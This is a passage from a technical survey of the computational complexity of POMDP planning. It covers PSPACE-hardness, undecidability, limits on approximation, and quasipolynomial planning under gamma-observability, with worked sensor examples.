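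With 100 variables, half of them set by coins, a policy may need a different response to each of 2^50 sequences of tosses, or about 10^15. The POMDP itself remains small, with a horizon of about two steps per variable in the original construction. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis later corrected a misprint in that horizon, changing 2m+2 steps to 2n+2 in an *Erratum*. The problem is hard even without sensor noise, since the observations in the game are exact. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) also point out in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that any POMDP with random observations can be converted into one with deterministic observations with a polynomial increase in size.

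A false formula may fail for only one clause and one sequence of coin tosses. If coins set k of the variables, the value can then be as high as 1 − 1/(m·2^k), which is very close to 1 when k is large. This reduction therefore shows only that exact planning is hard, and proving that near-optimal planning is hard requires other constructions.

Exact planning is also no harder than PSPACE, because a computer can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and a few running totals for each step on it. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. This works only if the horizon is fairly short, and Bernstein and colleagues assume that it is smaller than the number of states. Without such a limit, a single branch could be far longer than the input, since a horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down.

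Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent with polynomial time and memory probably can't carry out an optimal policy, even after unlimited computation before it starts.

The formula game suggests why optimal play may have no short, fast program. If such a program always existed, a quantified formula would be true exactly when there is a short program that satisfies every clause for every sequence of tosses. This statement has one "there is" followed by one "for every", however many alternations the formula has. Complexity theorists doubt that every formula with many alternations can be reduced to this form. An exact planning oracle may therefore be unable to return its answer in a usable form.

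### Planning without a deadline

These results assume a fixed number of steps. When the process can run forever, exact planning is impossible in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a POMDP has a policy worth more than a given threshold. The result holds for total reward, average reward per step, the probability of avoiding bad states, and discounted reward, where each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction as much as the previous step's. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, add that this answers a question Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis raised.

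The proof uses probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of symbols, each of which moves it at random to a new state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any string leaves it in an accepting state with probability above a threshold. This is equivalent to blind planning, where the symbols are actions, the string is the plan, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it stops in an accepting state. Unlike in the formula game, the string can be arbitrarily long. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) lists probabilistic planning among many problems whose undecidability follows from that of the emptiness problem.

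Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, gives three proofs that the emptiness problem is undecidable. The easiest to picture is Anne Condon and Richard Lipton's 1989 proof, which Madani and colleagues later published in detail. It starts from a two-counter machine, which has a finite program and two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it will halt.

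The agent must write out a transcript of a halting run, with each counter value as a row of repeated symbols. The automaton can easily check that the transcript follows the program. It can't directly check that a counter was copied correctly from one step to the next, because the counters can grow without limit and the automaton has only finitely many states.

Suppose the automaton reads i copies of the letter a and then j copies of b. To test whether i equals j, it tosses a red coin twice for each a, an orange coin twice for each b, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter. A coin is lucky if it comes up heads every time. If the red or orange coin is lucky and neither the blue nor the green coin is, the automaton records "different". If the blue or green coin is lucky and neither the red nor the orange coin is, it records "same". Otherwise it records nothing.

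When i = j, the automaton tosses every coin 2i times, so the two verdicts are equally likely. When i = 10 and j = 22, it tosses the red coin 20 times and the blue and green coins 32 times each. The red coin is lucky with probability 2^−20, and blue or green is lucky with probability at most 2^−31, so "different" is more than 2,000 times as likely as "same". The odds would be weaker if i and j were closer, so the automaton also tracks their difference modulo 12 and answers "different" at once unless the difference is a multiple of 12.

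Lucky coins are rare, so the agent has to repeat its transcript many times. For each copy, the automaton compares every pair of successive counter values. It labels the copy "correct" if every comparison returns "same" and "incorrect" if every one returns "different". It accepts at the first "correct" copy and rejects after ten "incorrect" ones. If the machine halts, an agent that repeats the true transcript often enough gets the automaton to accept with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every transcript contains a mistake, and the automaton rejects with probability at least 0.99 whatever the agent plays. An algorithm for the emptiness problem could therefore decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

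Rote estimates that a run of t steps needs about 5 × 4^(t²) copies, or about 8 × 10^60 for ten steps. Nobody can bound the number of steps in advance.

Rote shows that the problem stays undecidable even for one small, fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols, where only the starting distribution varies. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), the threshold question also stays undecidable if the agent may use only finite memory.

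The gap between 0.99 and 0.01 means that even a rough approximation of the best value cannot be computed. Madani and colleagues limit this claim to undiscounted objectives. With discounting, distant rewards contribute little to the total, so a planner can cut off the process after enough steps and approximate the best value to any desired precision. Comparing the best value exactly with the threshold remains undecidable, because the two may be equal and no sequence of closer approximations can confirm that they are.

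For learning algorithms with fixed-length episodes, the relevant obstacle is PSPACE-completeness, not undecidability. A natural question is whether better observations remove this obstacle.

### Showing the state half the time

In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (October 2026), Bovy, Probine and colleagues determined how hard exact planning is for several kinds of POMDP. They proved that it is PSPACE-hard for revealing POMDPs, in which every state has a non-zero chance of producing an observation unique to it. This holds even if the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2 at every step.

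They start from the formula game, with rewards shifted so that a satisfied clause earns 0 and an unsatisfied one earns less than 0. Some policy then has value 0 exactly when the formula is true. Next they let the agent see the state with probability 1/2 at each step. If the formula is true, the agent can ignore these extra observations and still get 0. If it is false, consider the runs in which the state never appears. On these the agent is playing the original game, where every policy loses something on average. These runs have probability (1/2)^H, and no run can earn more than 0, so

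value in the revealing game ≤ (1/2)^H × value in the original game < 0.

The exact value therefore still tells whether the formula is true.

In the four-clause example, let an unsatisfied clause cost 1, so that the blind agent's value is −1/4. Suppose instead that the agent sees the state with probability 1/2 before each of its two choices. If it sees the clause before either choice, it can satisfy it, because y can still satisfy a clause that x has not. The agent loses only if the state stays hidden both times and its two guesses fail, which happens with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The best value is therefore −1/16, which is closer to 0 but still below it.

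The state stays hidden for all 100 steps with probability 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. A policy that acts badly on those runs loses almost no expected reward, but an exact planner must still act optimally on them. The hardness proof uses only these runs, so it implies very little about planners that are allowed small errors.

There is also reason to expect fast approximation. Each time the agent sees the state, the earlier history becomes irrelevant, so a planner only has to prepare for the stretches in between. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance that the state ever stays hidden for 20 steps in a row is below 1 in 10,000. A planner that ignores such stretches has far fewer histories to consider and loses very little reward. Revealing POMDPs of this kind are also γ-observable with γ at least 1/2, so the quasipolynomial-time planner by Golowich and colleagues applies to them.

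These POMDPs also meet the α-weakly revealing condition, with α at least 1/2. The exact optimistic planning step in OOM-UCB and OMLE is therefore PSPACE-hard even when the confidence set contains a single, very informative POMDP. Both algorithms can work with a close approximation, so this result applies only to the exact version of their oracle.

Revealing the state makes more of a difference for processes that run forever. Bovy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that several problems, such as whether a policy can reach a target state with at least a given probability, are decidable for revealing POMDPs, whereas most such problems are undecidable for general POMDPs.

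### Seeing the state or nothing

A revealing POMDP may give other signals when it doesn't show the state, and in the formula game these signals report the coin tosses. Bovy and colleagues also studied POMDPs where the agent sees either the state or nothing at each step. Exact planning in these is NP-complete, whether the chance of seeing the state is the same everywhere, as in intermittently observable MDPs, or varies from state to state, as in semi-observable MDPs.

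The problem is in NP because the best policy fits in a small table, and a computer can check a proposed table in polynomial time, though it may not be able to find the best one. Between sightings of the state, the agent gets no information, so its actions follow a fixed sequence. It only needs to know which state it last saw, when it saw it, and what time it is now. If the machine's sensor either showed the true condition or failed, a policy for 20 steps would need at most 440 entries, compared with half a million for step 20 alone when the operator has to respond to every pattern of alarms. Hardness follows from the blind formula game, by the same (1/2)^H argument.

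### Several possible environments

Bovy and colleagues also considered an agent that has a finite list of candidate POMDPs and seeks the policy whose worst-case value across them is highest. Optimistic planning looks for the best case instead, so with a short list, the planner can solve each POMDP separately and keep the one with the highest value. The worst case is harder because one policy has to work in every POMDP, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

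| What the agent sees | One known environment | Worst of several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The state | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any observations, with deterministic transitions and observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The state or nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The state at times, other signals otherwise | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

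The jump in the top row happens even if the environments differ only in how they label the states. If the agent in the four-clause example sees a label from 1 to 4 that identifies the hidden clause, then in one known environment it can satisfy that clause and always earn 1. Adding three environments with the same game but with the labels shifted by one, two and three places makes label 1 stand for a different clause in each environment. Any setting the agent plays when it sees label 1 will then fail in one of them, and the same is true of the other labels. The best worst-case value is 3/4 again, as if the clause were hidden.

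This jump in complexity does not occur for blind POMDPs. If an adversary picks the environment at random, the environments combine into one larger POMDP whose hidden state includes the environment. This larger POMDP is blind if the originals are. Bovy and colleagues use this to show that the best worst-case policy for n environments is a random mixture of at most n action sequences, which can be checked in polynomial time.

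The same argument applies to deterministic POMDPs, where the starting state is the only source of randomness. Under a given policy, each starting state leads to a single run, so the policy only has to specify actions for at most S runs. The PSPACE-hardness of ordinary planning therefore depends on randomness during the episode.

The problem stays in NP if the environments differ only in their probability of revealing the state, and within each environment that probability is the same for every state and strictly between 0 and 1. The environment with the lowest probability is then the worst, because seeing the state more often never reduces the best achievable value, so the planner has to solve only that environment.

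## Is a near-optimal or a simpler policy easier to find?

OOM-UCB and OMLE aim only for an epsilon-suboptimal policy, and their oracles may make small errors. The PSPACE-hardness proof doesn't rule out an efficient oracle of this kind, because a false formula may lower the agent's expected reward by only an exponentially small amount. As Golowich and colleagues point out, the 1987 theorem by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis shows hardness only for exponentially small additive errors when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

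The blind game has a larger gap, because the agent loses at least 1/m when a formula with m clauses is unsatisfiable. Unless P equals NP, this gap rules out a planner that runs in time polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the POMDP, since running it with ε = 1/(2m) would determine whether the formula is satisfiable. It doesn't rule out a planner that is fast for a fixed error such as 0.1.

### Repeating the game

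Every blind plan for the earlier four-clause formula has value 3/4. In an eight-trial version, a hidden clause is drawn at random for each trial, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it satisfies all eight. The best plan then has value (3/4)^8, or about 0.10, because every assignment has a 3/4 chance of satisfying each new clause, even if the agent changes its assignment between trials. If the formula were satisfiable, repeating a satisfying assignment would still have value 1.

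A planner that always comes within 0.5 of the best value would therefore let us determine whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, the planner must return a plan worth at least 0.5, and otherwise no such plan exists. A computer can quickly calculate the returned plan's value to tell which case holds.

For m clauses, Lusena and colleagues chain m² copies of the game, which brings the value for an unsatisfiable formula down to

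(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m).

With 100 clauses, one trial may have a value of 0.99, but 10,000 trials have a value below 4 × 10^−44. The POMDP grows only by a factor of m², so the translation takes polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time planner for blind POMDPs can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, or any fixed additive error below 1 when the total reward is at most 1. Burago, De Rougemont and Slissenko (1996), in *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes*, had already proved that even a very weak approximation is NP-hard in the blind case.

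The cap on total reward matters for additive errors. Lusena and colleagues allow rewards of any size, so a planner with an error of 10 could multiply every reward by 1,000 and reduce its error to 0.01 in the original units. Under that convention, achieving a constant additive error is as hard as achieving an arbitrarily small multiplicative error. Learning theorems usually cap the total reward, and the repeated game stays within that cap.

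### Near-optimal play with observations

Repetition alone can't strengthen the PSPACE proof in the same way. If the agent loses only 1/(m·2^k) per trial when the formula is false, where k is the number of variables set by coin flips, it takes about m·2^k trials to make the total loss large.

Lusena and colleagues instead start from a construction in Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions that a powerful prover can settle for a checker who tosses coins. The construction turns any PSPACE question into a formula game with coin tosses. If the answer is yes, the agent can satisfy the whole formula with probability above 1 − 2^(−c), where the designer chooses c. If the answer is no, the probability is below 2^(−c) whatever the agent does.

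The world now has to check the whole formula, because an agent that satisfies 99 clauses out of 100 would usually pass a test of one random clause. It also can't store the whole assignment in the hidden state, which would take 2^n states for n variables. Lusena and colleagues get round this with a game in rounds:

1. The world secretly picks one variable and guesses its value.
2. The agent and the coins set all the variables in turn, and the agent sees the results. If the secret guess turns out wrong, the round ends with no reward.
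3. The world goes through the formula and asks the agent to repeat the values. Satisfying every clause earns 2. If the agent contradicts the stored value, it gets nothing in this round or any later one.

An agent could pass any formula by changing its answers from clause to clause, but each change risks involving the stored variable, which would lose the agent all future rewards. Inconsistent answers can therefore add at most about 2n to the total reward, however many rounds there are. With n = 20 variables, c = 7 and 1,000 rounds, the best value is above 992 if the answer to the original question is yes and below 48 if it is no. This gap is nearly half of 2,000, the most any run can earn.

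Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the best value of every POMDP to within a constant factor, or to within a small constant additive error when the total reward is capped. The theorem is about the value because a policy that responds to the whole history may be too long to write down. Golowich and colleagues build on the proof by Lusena and colleagues. They also credit PSPACE-hardness for constant errors to Littman's 1994 work and to Burago and colleagues, but Littman's result concerns memoryless policies, and Burago and colleagues report NP-hardness.

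Approximation can still be much easier than exact planning for some kinds of POMDP. Burago and colleagues studied an agent that tries to reach a target and sees only the "colour" of its current state. If at most a fixed number of states share any colour, finding the best policy remains NP-hard, but polynomial-time approximation is possible. In the constructions above, by contrast, the number of states that look alike grows with the formula.

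### Settling for a simpler policy

A planner could also look for the best policy of a simpler kind instead of the best policy overall. The table shows how hard this is when the POMDP's probabilities and rewards are listed in full. The middle column covers the problem of deciding whether some policy of that kind has value at least K.

| Kind of policy | Threshold question | Coming within a constant factor of the best of its kind |
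|---|---|---|
| Any policy | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard |
| Short program that can use the whole history | NP^PP-complete | At least NP-hard |
| Controller with a given number of memory states | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Memoryless | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| One random mix of actions, repeated at every step | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Open as of 2012 |
| One action, repeated at every step | In P | In P |

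Littman proved the memoryless case NP-hard with a game, described by Lusena and colleagues, in which the environment goes through a formula clause by clause and shows the agent one variable name at a time. The agent answers true or false. An answer that satisfies the clause moves the game to the next clause, and any other answer moves it to the next variable in the same clause. The agent earns 1 if it satisfies every clause and 0 if it fails one. A memoryless agent has to give the same answer each time it sees "x", so it earns 1 only if its answers satisfy the formula.

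Finding a policy even as good as the average memoryless policy is hard. When the formula is satisfiable, the average value is above zero, and only policies that satisfy the formula get any reward.

The same game is easy for an agent that counts its steps. With the four-clause formula, it can answer "true" to x in the first two clauses, which contain x, and "false" in the other two, which contain "not x". It always earns 1, while every memoryless policy earns 0. Here, requiring a memoryless policy makes planning harder and eliminates the reward.

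Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an even smaller example. There are two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. Action A earns R in the first state and moves to the second, and B earns R in the second state and moves back. The wrong action loses R and leaves the state unchanged. For R = 1 and 100 steps, the results are:

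| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −98 at best |
| A fair coin toss at every step | 0 on average |
| A and B in alternation | 98 at worst |

A policy can alternate with a single bit of memory. The gaps grow in proportion to R, so a memoryless policy can be worse than the best policy by any amount.

Randomising can help a memoryless agent, but the best random mix of actions can be hard to find. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) proved this in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* for an agent that has no observations or memory and draws its actions from the same distribution at every step. Their reduction uses a graph in which every point has three neighbours. At each step the agent chooses a point and moves there, and it is penalised if it chooses its current point or one of that point's neighbours.

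Take the corners of a cube. An agent that picks among all eight corners at random pays half the time. If it picks only among four corners that are not neighbours of one another, it pays only when it repeats a corner, a quarter of the time. In general, the lowest long-run penalty rate is 1/j, where j is the size of the largest set of points with no two adjacent. Finding j is NP-hard. (With one bit of memory, the agent could jump back and forth between two non-adjacent corners and never pay after the first jump.)

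It is also unclear whether this problem is in NP. The best probabilities may involve square roots, and Vlassis and colleagues showed that the threshold question is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, which nobody has proved to be in NP. They also found an easy special case. If every action is as likely to move the agent from s to s′ as from s′ to s, and the reward in each state is proportional to the chance of starting there, then repeating some single action forever is optimal.

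### Small controllers and short programs

A finite-state controller is a more useful compromise. It has a fixed number of memory states, each with an action attached, and the observation determines the next memory state. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) proved that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard. The proof pairs each memory state with each state of the world to make a larger POMDP in which the agent sees only the memory part. The controller is a memoryless policy for this larger problem, so Littman's result applies.

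The number of candidate controllers grows quickly with memory. The machine, with three actions and two observations, has about 5.3 million controllers with four memory states and about 6 × 10^24 with ten. Meuleau and colleagues use a branch-and-bound search that drops a partial controller when even its most optimistic completion is worse than a controller already found. They compute the optimistic value by giving the partial controller access to the hidden state. The method works well on large POMDPs, but the search time rises steeply with the size of the controller.

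A short program can do more than a controller of similar size because it can store and process the whole history. But the exact value of the program's policy is harder to compute, since this may require adding up rewards over exponentially many histories. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that evaluating such a policy is complete for PP, a class that includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make the formula true.

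Finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, describe this as the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. A typical problem is to decide whether the x variables in a formula can be set so that more than half of the settings of the y variables satisfy it. The class lies between NP and PSPACE, so restricting the search to short programs helps in theory, but planning is still very unlikely to be fast.

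Littman and colleagues found the same complexity class for fixed sequences of actions when the problem is described compactly, for example by using thirty true-or-false properties to represent about a billion states. The problem is NP-complete when the states are listed one by one.

### Policies with no short description

Searching for a simple policy makes sense only if a good one exists. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis cast doubt on whether simple optimal policies always exist, assuming that PSPACE differs from Σ₂ᵖ, the class of questions with one "there is" followed by one "for every". Golowich and colleagues extended this result to near-optimal policies and to descriptions of quasipolynomial length. A description counts if a fixed polynomial-time program can compute the next action from it and the history so far.

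Their proof relies on the large gap in the construction by Lusena and colleagues. If every POMDP had a near-optimal policy with a short description, then whenever the answer to a PSPACE question is yes, the description for the corresponding POMDP would serve as a proof. Anyone could check it by simulating the policy and averaging the rewards. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, about 270 simulated episodes give the value to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. A high average would be strong evidence that the answer is yes, because no policy scores well when the answer is no.

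All PSPACE questions would then have fairly short proofs that a computer could check by sampling. Golowich and colleagues show that this would collapse the exponential hierarchy to its second level. The hierarchy sorts questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate over exponentially long strings, and if it collapsed, alternations beyond the second level would add no new questions. Most complexity theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses.

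Sampling would not work for exactly optimal policies, because a few hundred episodes would almost certainly miss a loss that occurs on only one of 2^50 sequences of coin tosses.

For some POMDPs, even a planner with unlimited time could not produce a near-optimal policy that an agent could store and run efficiently. A similar problem can arise with full observation. Liberatore (2002) proved that some MDPs with compactly described state spaces have optimal policies that need exponential space even in compact form.

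### What this implies for a particular POMDP

These theorems rule out a fast algorithm that does well on every POMDP, but Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many. They conclude that developers should not waste time trying to guarantee both speed and quality. That advice is reasonable for POMDPs in general, but the approximation result by Burago and colleagues shows that it is too strong for narrower classes.

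It is sometimes possible to check how close a simple policy is to optimal on a particular problem without solving the POMDP. Letting the agent see the state can only help, so the value of the resulting MDP, which is easy to compute, is an upper bound on what any policy can earn. Suppose the machine is healthy and two steps remain. An operator who could see its condition would earn 1.9 on average. The rule "run, then run again unless the alarm sounds" earns 1.72, so it is within 0.18 of optimal. This check doesn't help in the eight-trial formula game, where an agent that sees the clause always earns 1, so the bound is 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

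Another approach, certainty equivalence, estimates the state and then acts as if the estimate were correct. It can perform poorly when information is valuable. With two steps left and a 0.39 probability of a fault, the machine is probably healthy, so this policy runs it and loses at least 0.63 compared with inspecting. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) bounds such losses and cites the PSPACE-hardness of optimal planning as a reason to consider these policies.

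The hard examples in this section also depend on observations that reveal nothing about part of the state, such as the hidden clause or the stored variable. Their α is therefore 0, so the theorems above don't show how hard it is to implement an approximate oracle for OOM-UCB or OMLE, which consider only weakly revealing POMDPs.

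## Does planning become easier when every observation carries information?

Planning becomes easier when every observation carries information, but only for near-optimal policies. In the simpler of the two 1987 hardness proofs, the agent sees nothing, which led Golowich and colleagues to ask what happens if every observation has to carry some information about the state. They found a planner that runs in quasipolynomial time whatever the transitions are, and proved that no planner can be much faster under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Exact planning stays PSPACE-hard even when the agent sees the state half the time.

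### Measuring how informative a sensor is

Their condition, γ-observability, requires that at every step, for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Zb − Zb′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and Zb is the distribution of the observation under belief b. The left side cannot exceed ‖b − b′‖₁, so γ is at most 1. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour introduced the condition in 2007 for processes without actions and called it "value of observation".

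An operator who believes the machine is faulty with probability b expects an alarm with probability 0.15 + 0.7b. Two operators' alarm probabilities differ by 0.7 times the difference in their beliefs, so γ = 0.7.

Another sensor, for any number of states S, shows the true state half the time and otherwise shows a state picked at random. It shows state i with probability b(i)/2 + 1/(2S). The second term is the same for every belief, so the sensor halves all differences between beliefs and γ = 0.5. With 1,000 states, about half the readings are wrong, and a wrong reading looks the same as a correct one. Golowich and colleagues believe that nobody had found an efficient planner even for this simple sensor before their work.

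γ can be small even with several fairly accurate sensors. Suppose a plant has ten machines, each with its own 85% accurate sensor. Take two beliefs, one uniform over the patterns with an even number of broken machines and the other uniform over those with an odd number. These beliefs have no state in common, but a single sensor error makes an even pattern read as an odd one. The distance between the resulting distributions of readings is only 0.7^10 times the distance between the beliefs. No other pair of beliefs gives a smaller ratio, so γ is about 0.028. The plant has 1,024 states, and γ would keep shrinking at roughly the rate 1/√S as the plant grew. The running times below depend on 1/γ² or 1/γ⁴, which are about 1,250 and 1.6 million for the plant.

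The condition also requires at least as many observations as states. The ten sensors just manage this, since they can show 1,024 patterns.

Golowich and colleagues put no condition on the transitions because the designer of a system often can't change how its state evolves but can buy a better sensor. Earlier work had usually assumed that the transitions mix, meaning that the starting state soon has little effect on the current one. In a POMDP that assumption would have to hold for every action, and inspecting the machine violates it because the machine's state doesn't change while it is stopped.

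Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) proved in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that computing the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard. Their proof turns any graph into a sensor whose states are the points of the graph. The sensor picks a random edge and shows "plus" if the state is at one end, "minus" if it is at the other, and either sign with equal probability if it is at neither. The sensor does badly at telling two groups of points apart if few edges connect them. For example, take two triangles joined by a single edge, and suppose the state is equally likely to be any point of one triangle. The six triangle edges give no information about which triangle it is in, and the joining edge gives only a little, so γ is 1/21. In general, finding γ means finding the two groups of points that the sensor is worst at telling apart, and the number of ways to split the graph grows exponentially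 with its size.

A lower bound on γ is enough for a planner. The smallest singular value α is easy to compute and gives γ ≥ α/√S, but this bound can be far below γ when there are many states.

### Forgetting a wrong starting belief

The algorithm works because informative observations make the agent's distant past nearly irrelevant. Suppose two operators watch the same machine for two runs. One knows that it started healthy, while the other gives that a 50% chance. Both update their beliefs with Bayes' rule on the same readings.

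If the alarm sounds twice, the first operator's belief in a fault goes from 0 to 0.39 to 0.82, and the second's goes from 0.50 to 0.87 to 0.98. The gap between them goes from 0.50 to 0.49 to 0.16. The first alarm hardly brings them closer, and the second brings them much closer. Here are all the possible readings for two runs, with the probabilities that the first operator would give them:

| Readings | Probability | Belief, known start | Belief, unknown start | Gap |
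|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, silence | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Silence, alarm | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Alarm, silence | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Alarm, alarm | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The average gap falls from 0.23 after one run to 0.13 after two. This belief contraction holds only on average, and the gap is still 0.45 after an alarm followed by silence.

An observation can also widen the gap between the two operators' beliefs. Suppose a sensor is wrong 1% of the time, the first operator puts the chance of a fault at 1 in 10,000, and the second still puts it at one half. If the sensor shows a fault, the first operator concludes that the reading is probably an error and raises the estimate to only about 1%, while the second raises it to 99%. The gap grows from 0.50 to 0.98. However, the first operator expects such a reading only about 1% of the time, and after a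 reading of no fault, the two nearly agree.

The theorem by Golowich and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose we follow any fixed policy in a γ-observable POMDP, start a second belief from the uniform distribution at some step, and then update it and the true belief with the same actions and observations. After t more steps, the expected distance between the two beliefs is at most about S·(1 − cγ⁴)^t, for a constant c > 0.

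The average has to be over episodes, because a planner that covered every belief the agent might reach would still need exponentially many beliefs. Golowich and colleagues show this with a POMDP that has m equally likely starting states and a sensor that shows the state half the time and otherwise shows nothing. Each action corresponds to a pair of states (i, j) and moves the world to j if it was in i. If the sensor shows nothing for m steps, the agent can move probability between states in multiples of 1/m and reach nearly any distribution. Any grid that comes close to all of these beliefs has a size exponential in m. But m blank readings in a row have probability 2^−m, so a planner that handles such beliefs badly loses very little on average.

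### Why the beliefs contract

The proof measures the distance between the true belief b and the approximate belief b′ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which uses natural logarithms:

KL(b‖b′) = Σ_s b(s) · log( b(s) / b′(s) )

It is 0 when the beliefs agree. If b′ is uniform, it is at most log S for any b, which is why we start from a uniform belief.

Each step of an episode has two parts. First the world moves, and both beliefs pass through the same transition probabilities. This can't increase the KL divergence, by a standard result called the data processing inequality. Then the agent reads the sensor and applies Bayes' rule. The chain rule for KL divergence says exactly what a reading does on average:

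average KL after the reading = KL(b‖b′) − KL(Zb‖Zb′)

On average, a sensor reading reduces the divergence between two beliefs by the divergence between their predictions of that reading. For the two operators, the divergence starts at log 2, or 0.69, and the first run brings it down to 0.45. They now expect an alarm with probability 0.22 and 0.535, and the divergence between these predictions is 0.21, so the next reading brings the divergence between their beliefs down to about 0.25 on average. It falls to 0.13 if the sensor is silent and rises to 0.66 if the alarm sounds.

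Observability guarantees that the second term isn't too small. Pinsker's inequality says that a KL divergence is at least half the squared distance, so

KL(Zb‖Zb′) ≥ ½ · ‖Zb − Zb′‖₁² ≥ ½ · γ² · ‖b − b′‖₁²

Progress is slow when the two beliefs are already close. Suppose that the operators inspect the machine without changing its state. The first belief gives a fault probability 0, and the second gives it probability 0.001. The KL divergence is about 0.001, while the squared distance is only 0.000004. One reading then reduces the divergence by about 0.2% on average. If the second probability were one in a million, the reduction would be 0.0002%. Tracking the average KL divergence step by step therefore gives a window of order 1/(γ²δ), up to logarithms, to bring the beliefs within δ of each other. This is essentially the earlier result of Even-Dar and colleagues. The planner needs δ to be about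 1/H² or smaller, so the window would be longer than the whole episode.

The average hides what usually happens, though. With probability 0.85 the sensor is silent, and the second operator's 0.001 falls by a factor of 5.7. With probability 0.15 a false alarm raises it by the same factor. The average stays at almost exactly 0.001, because

0.85 / 5.7 + 0.15 × 5.7 ≈ 1

but the error shrinks almost six times as often as it grows. Averaging the square root of the divergence shows the progress, because the square root gives less weight to rare large values. One reading multiplies it on average by

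0.85 × 0.42 + 0.15 × 2.38 ≈ 0.71

The square root falls by 29% per reading, and it goes on doing so however close the beliefs are.

The proof has to handle every pair of beliefs, and it splits them into two cases. In the first, the divergence after a reading depends a lot on which reading arrives, as in the example. Averaging square roots then gives a clear drop. In the second, all readings lead to about the same divergence. Here Golowich and colleagues use observability a second time. They apply it to a vector that records how far each state's contribution to the divergence is from the average, and conclude that the contributions are nearly equal across states. Beliefs with this property can't have a tiny distance and a much larger divergence: ‖b − b′‖₁ is at least the smaller of ¼√KL and 1/10. While the divergence is below 1, the drop from Pinsker's inequality is therefore a fixed fraction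 of the divergence itself. Together the cases give

average √KL after the reading ≤ ( 1 − γ² / (2^14 · max(1, KL)) ) · √KL

One weakness remains, because the guaranteed drop is small while KL is large. A run of misleading readings might push it up. To limit this, the proof follows the largest ratio b(s)/b′(s) over all states. It starts at S or less, and its average never increases, so the probability that it ever exceeds S/δ is at most δ. The KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this ratio, so it stays below log(S/δ) except with probability δ. The resulting window is of order

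log(S/δ) · log(log(S)/δ) / γ²

which grows like the square of log(1/δ).

The square-root argument alone can't replace the product of logarithms with a sum. If the divergence fell steadily from its starting value of log S, it should take about log S steps to reach 1 and another log(1/δ) to reach δ². But it could jump back up with small probability after it has fallen. Golowich and colleagues describe a random process that satisfies their inequality, stays below the same ceiling, and still needs about log²(1/δ) steps.

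Their second proof uses a potential that punishes large values more heavily. It starts from the 2-Rényi divergence,

D₂(b‖b′) = log Σ_s b(s)² / b′(s)

and follows the quantity √(exp(D₂/4) − 1). When the beliefs are close, this behaves like the square root used before. When they are far apart, it grows exponentially in D₂, so a large jump in the divergence counts for a lot even if it is unlikely. The proof is longer, with more cases, but the cases rest on the same ideas. It shows that the potential shrinks on average by a fixed fraction at every step, whatever its current size. The window becomes log(S/δ)/γ⁴ up to a constant, so it saves a logarithm and loses a factor of 1/γ².

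In their paper on learning, Golowich and colleagues combine the two results by using the shorter of their two windows. They also allow non-uniform starting beliefs, with a parameter φ in place of 1/S.

The factor 1/γ² in the first window is the best possible. For example, if a machine never changes state and its sensor is right 51% of the time, then γ is 0.02. Telling the two states apart is like finding which way a coin with a 1% bias leans, which takes on the order of 1/γ², or a few thousand, tosses. Until the operator has made about that many observations, a wrong initial belief can still affect their current belief.

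### Planning with a short memory

Contraction means that the last L actions and observations are enough to reconstruct the belief approximately. The planner therefore treats this window as if it were the state of an ordinary MDP. Write w for a window, and b′(w) for the belief that comes from starting at the uniform distribution L steps ago and updating on w. In the first L steps, w is the whole history and b′(w) is exact. The planner works backwards from the last step and fills in a table:

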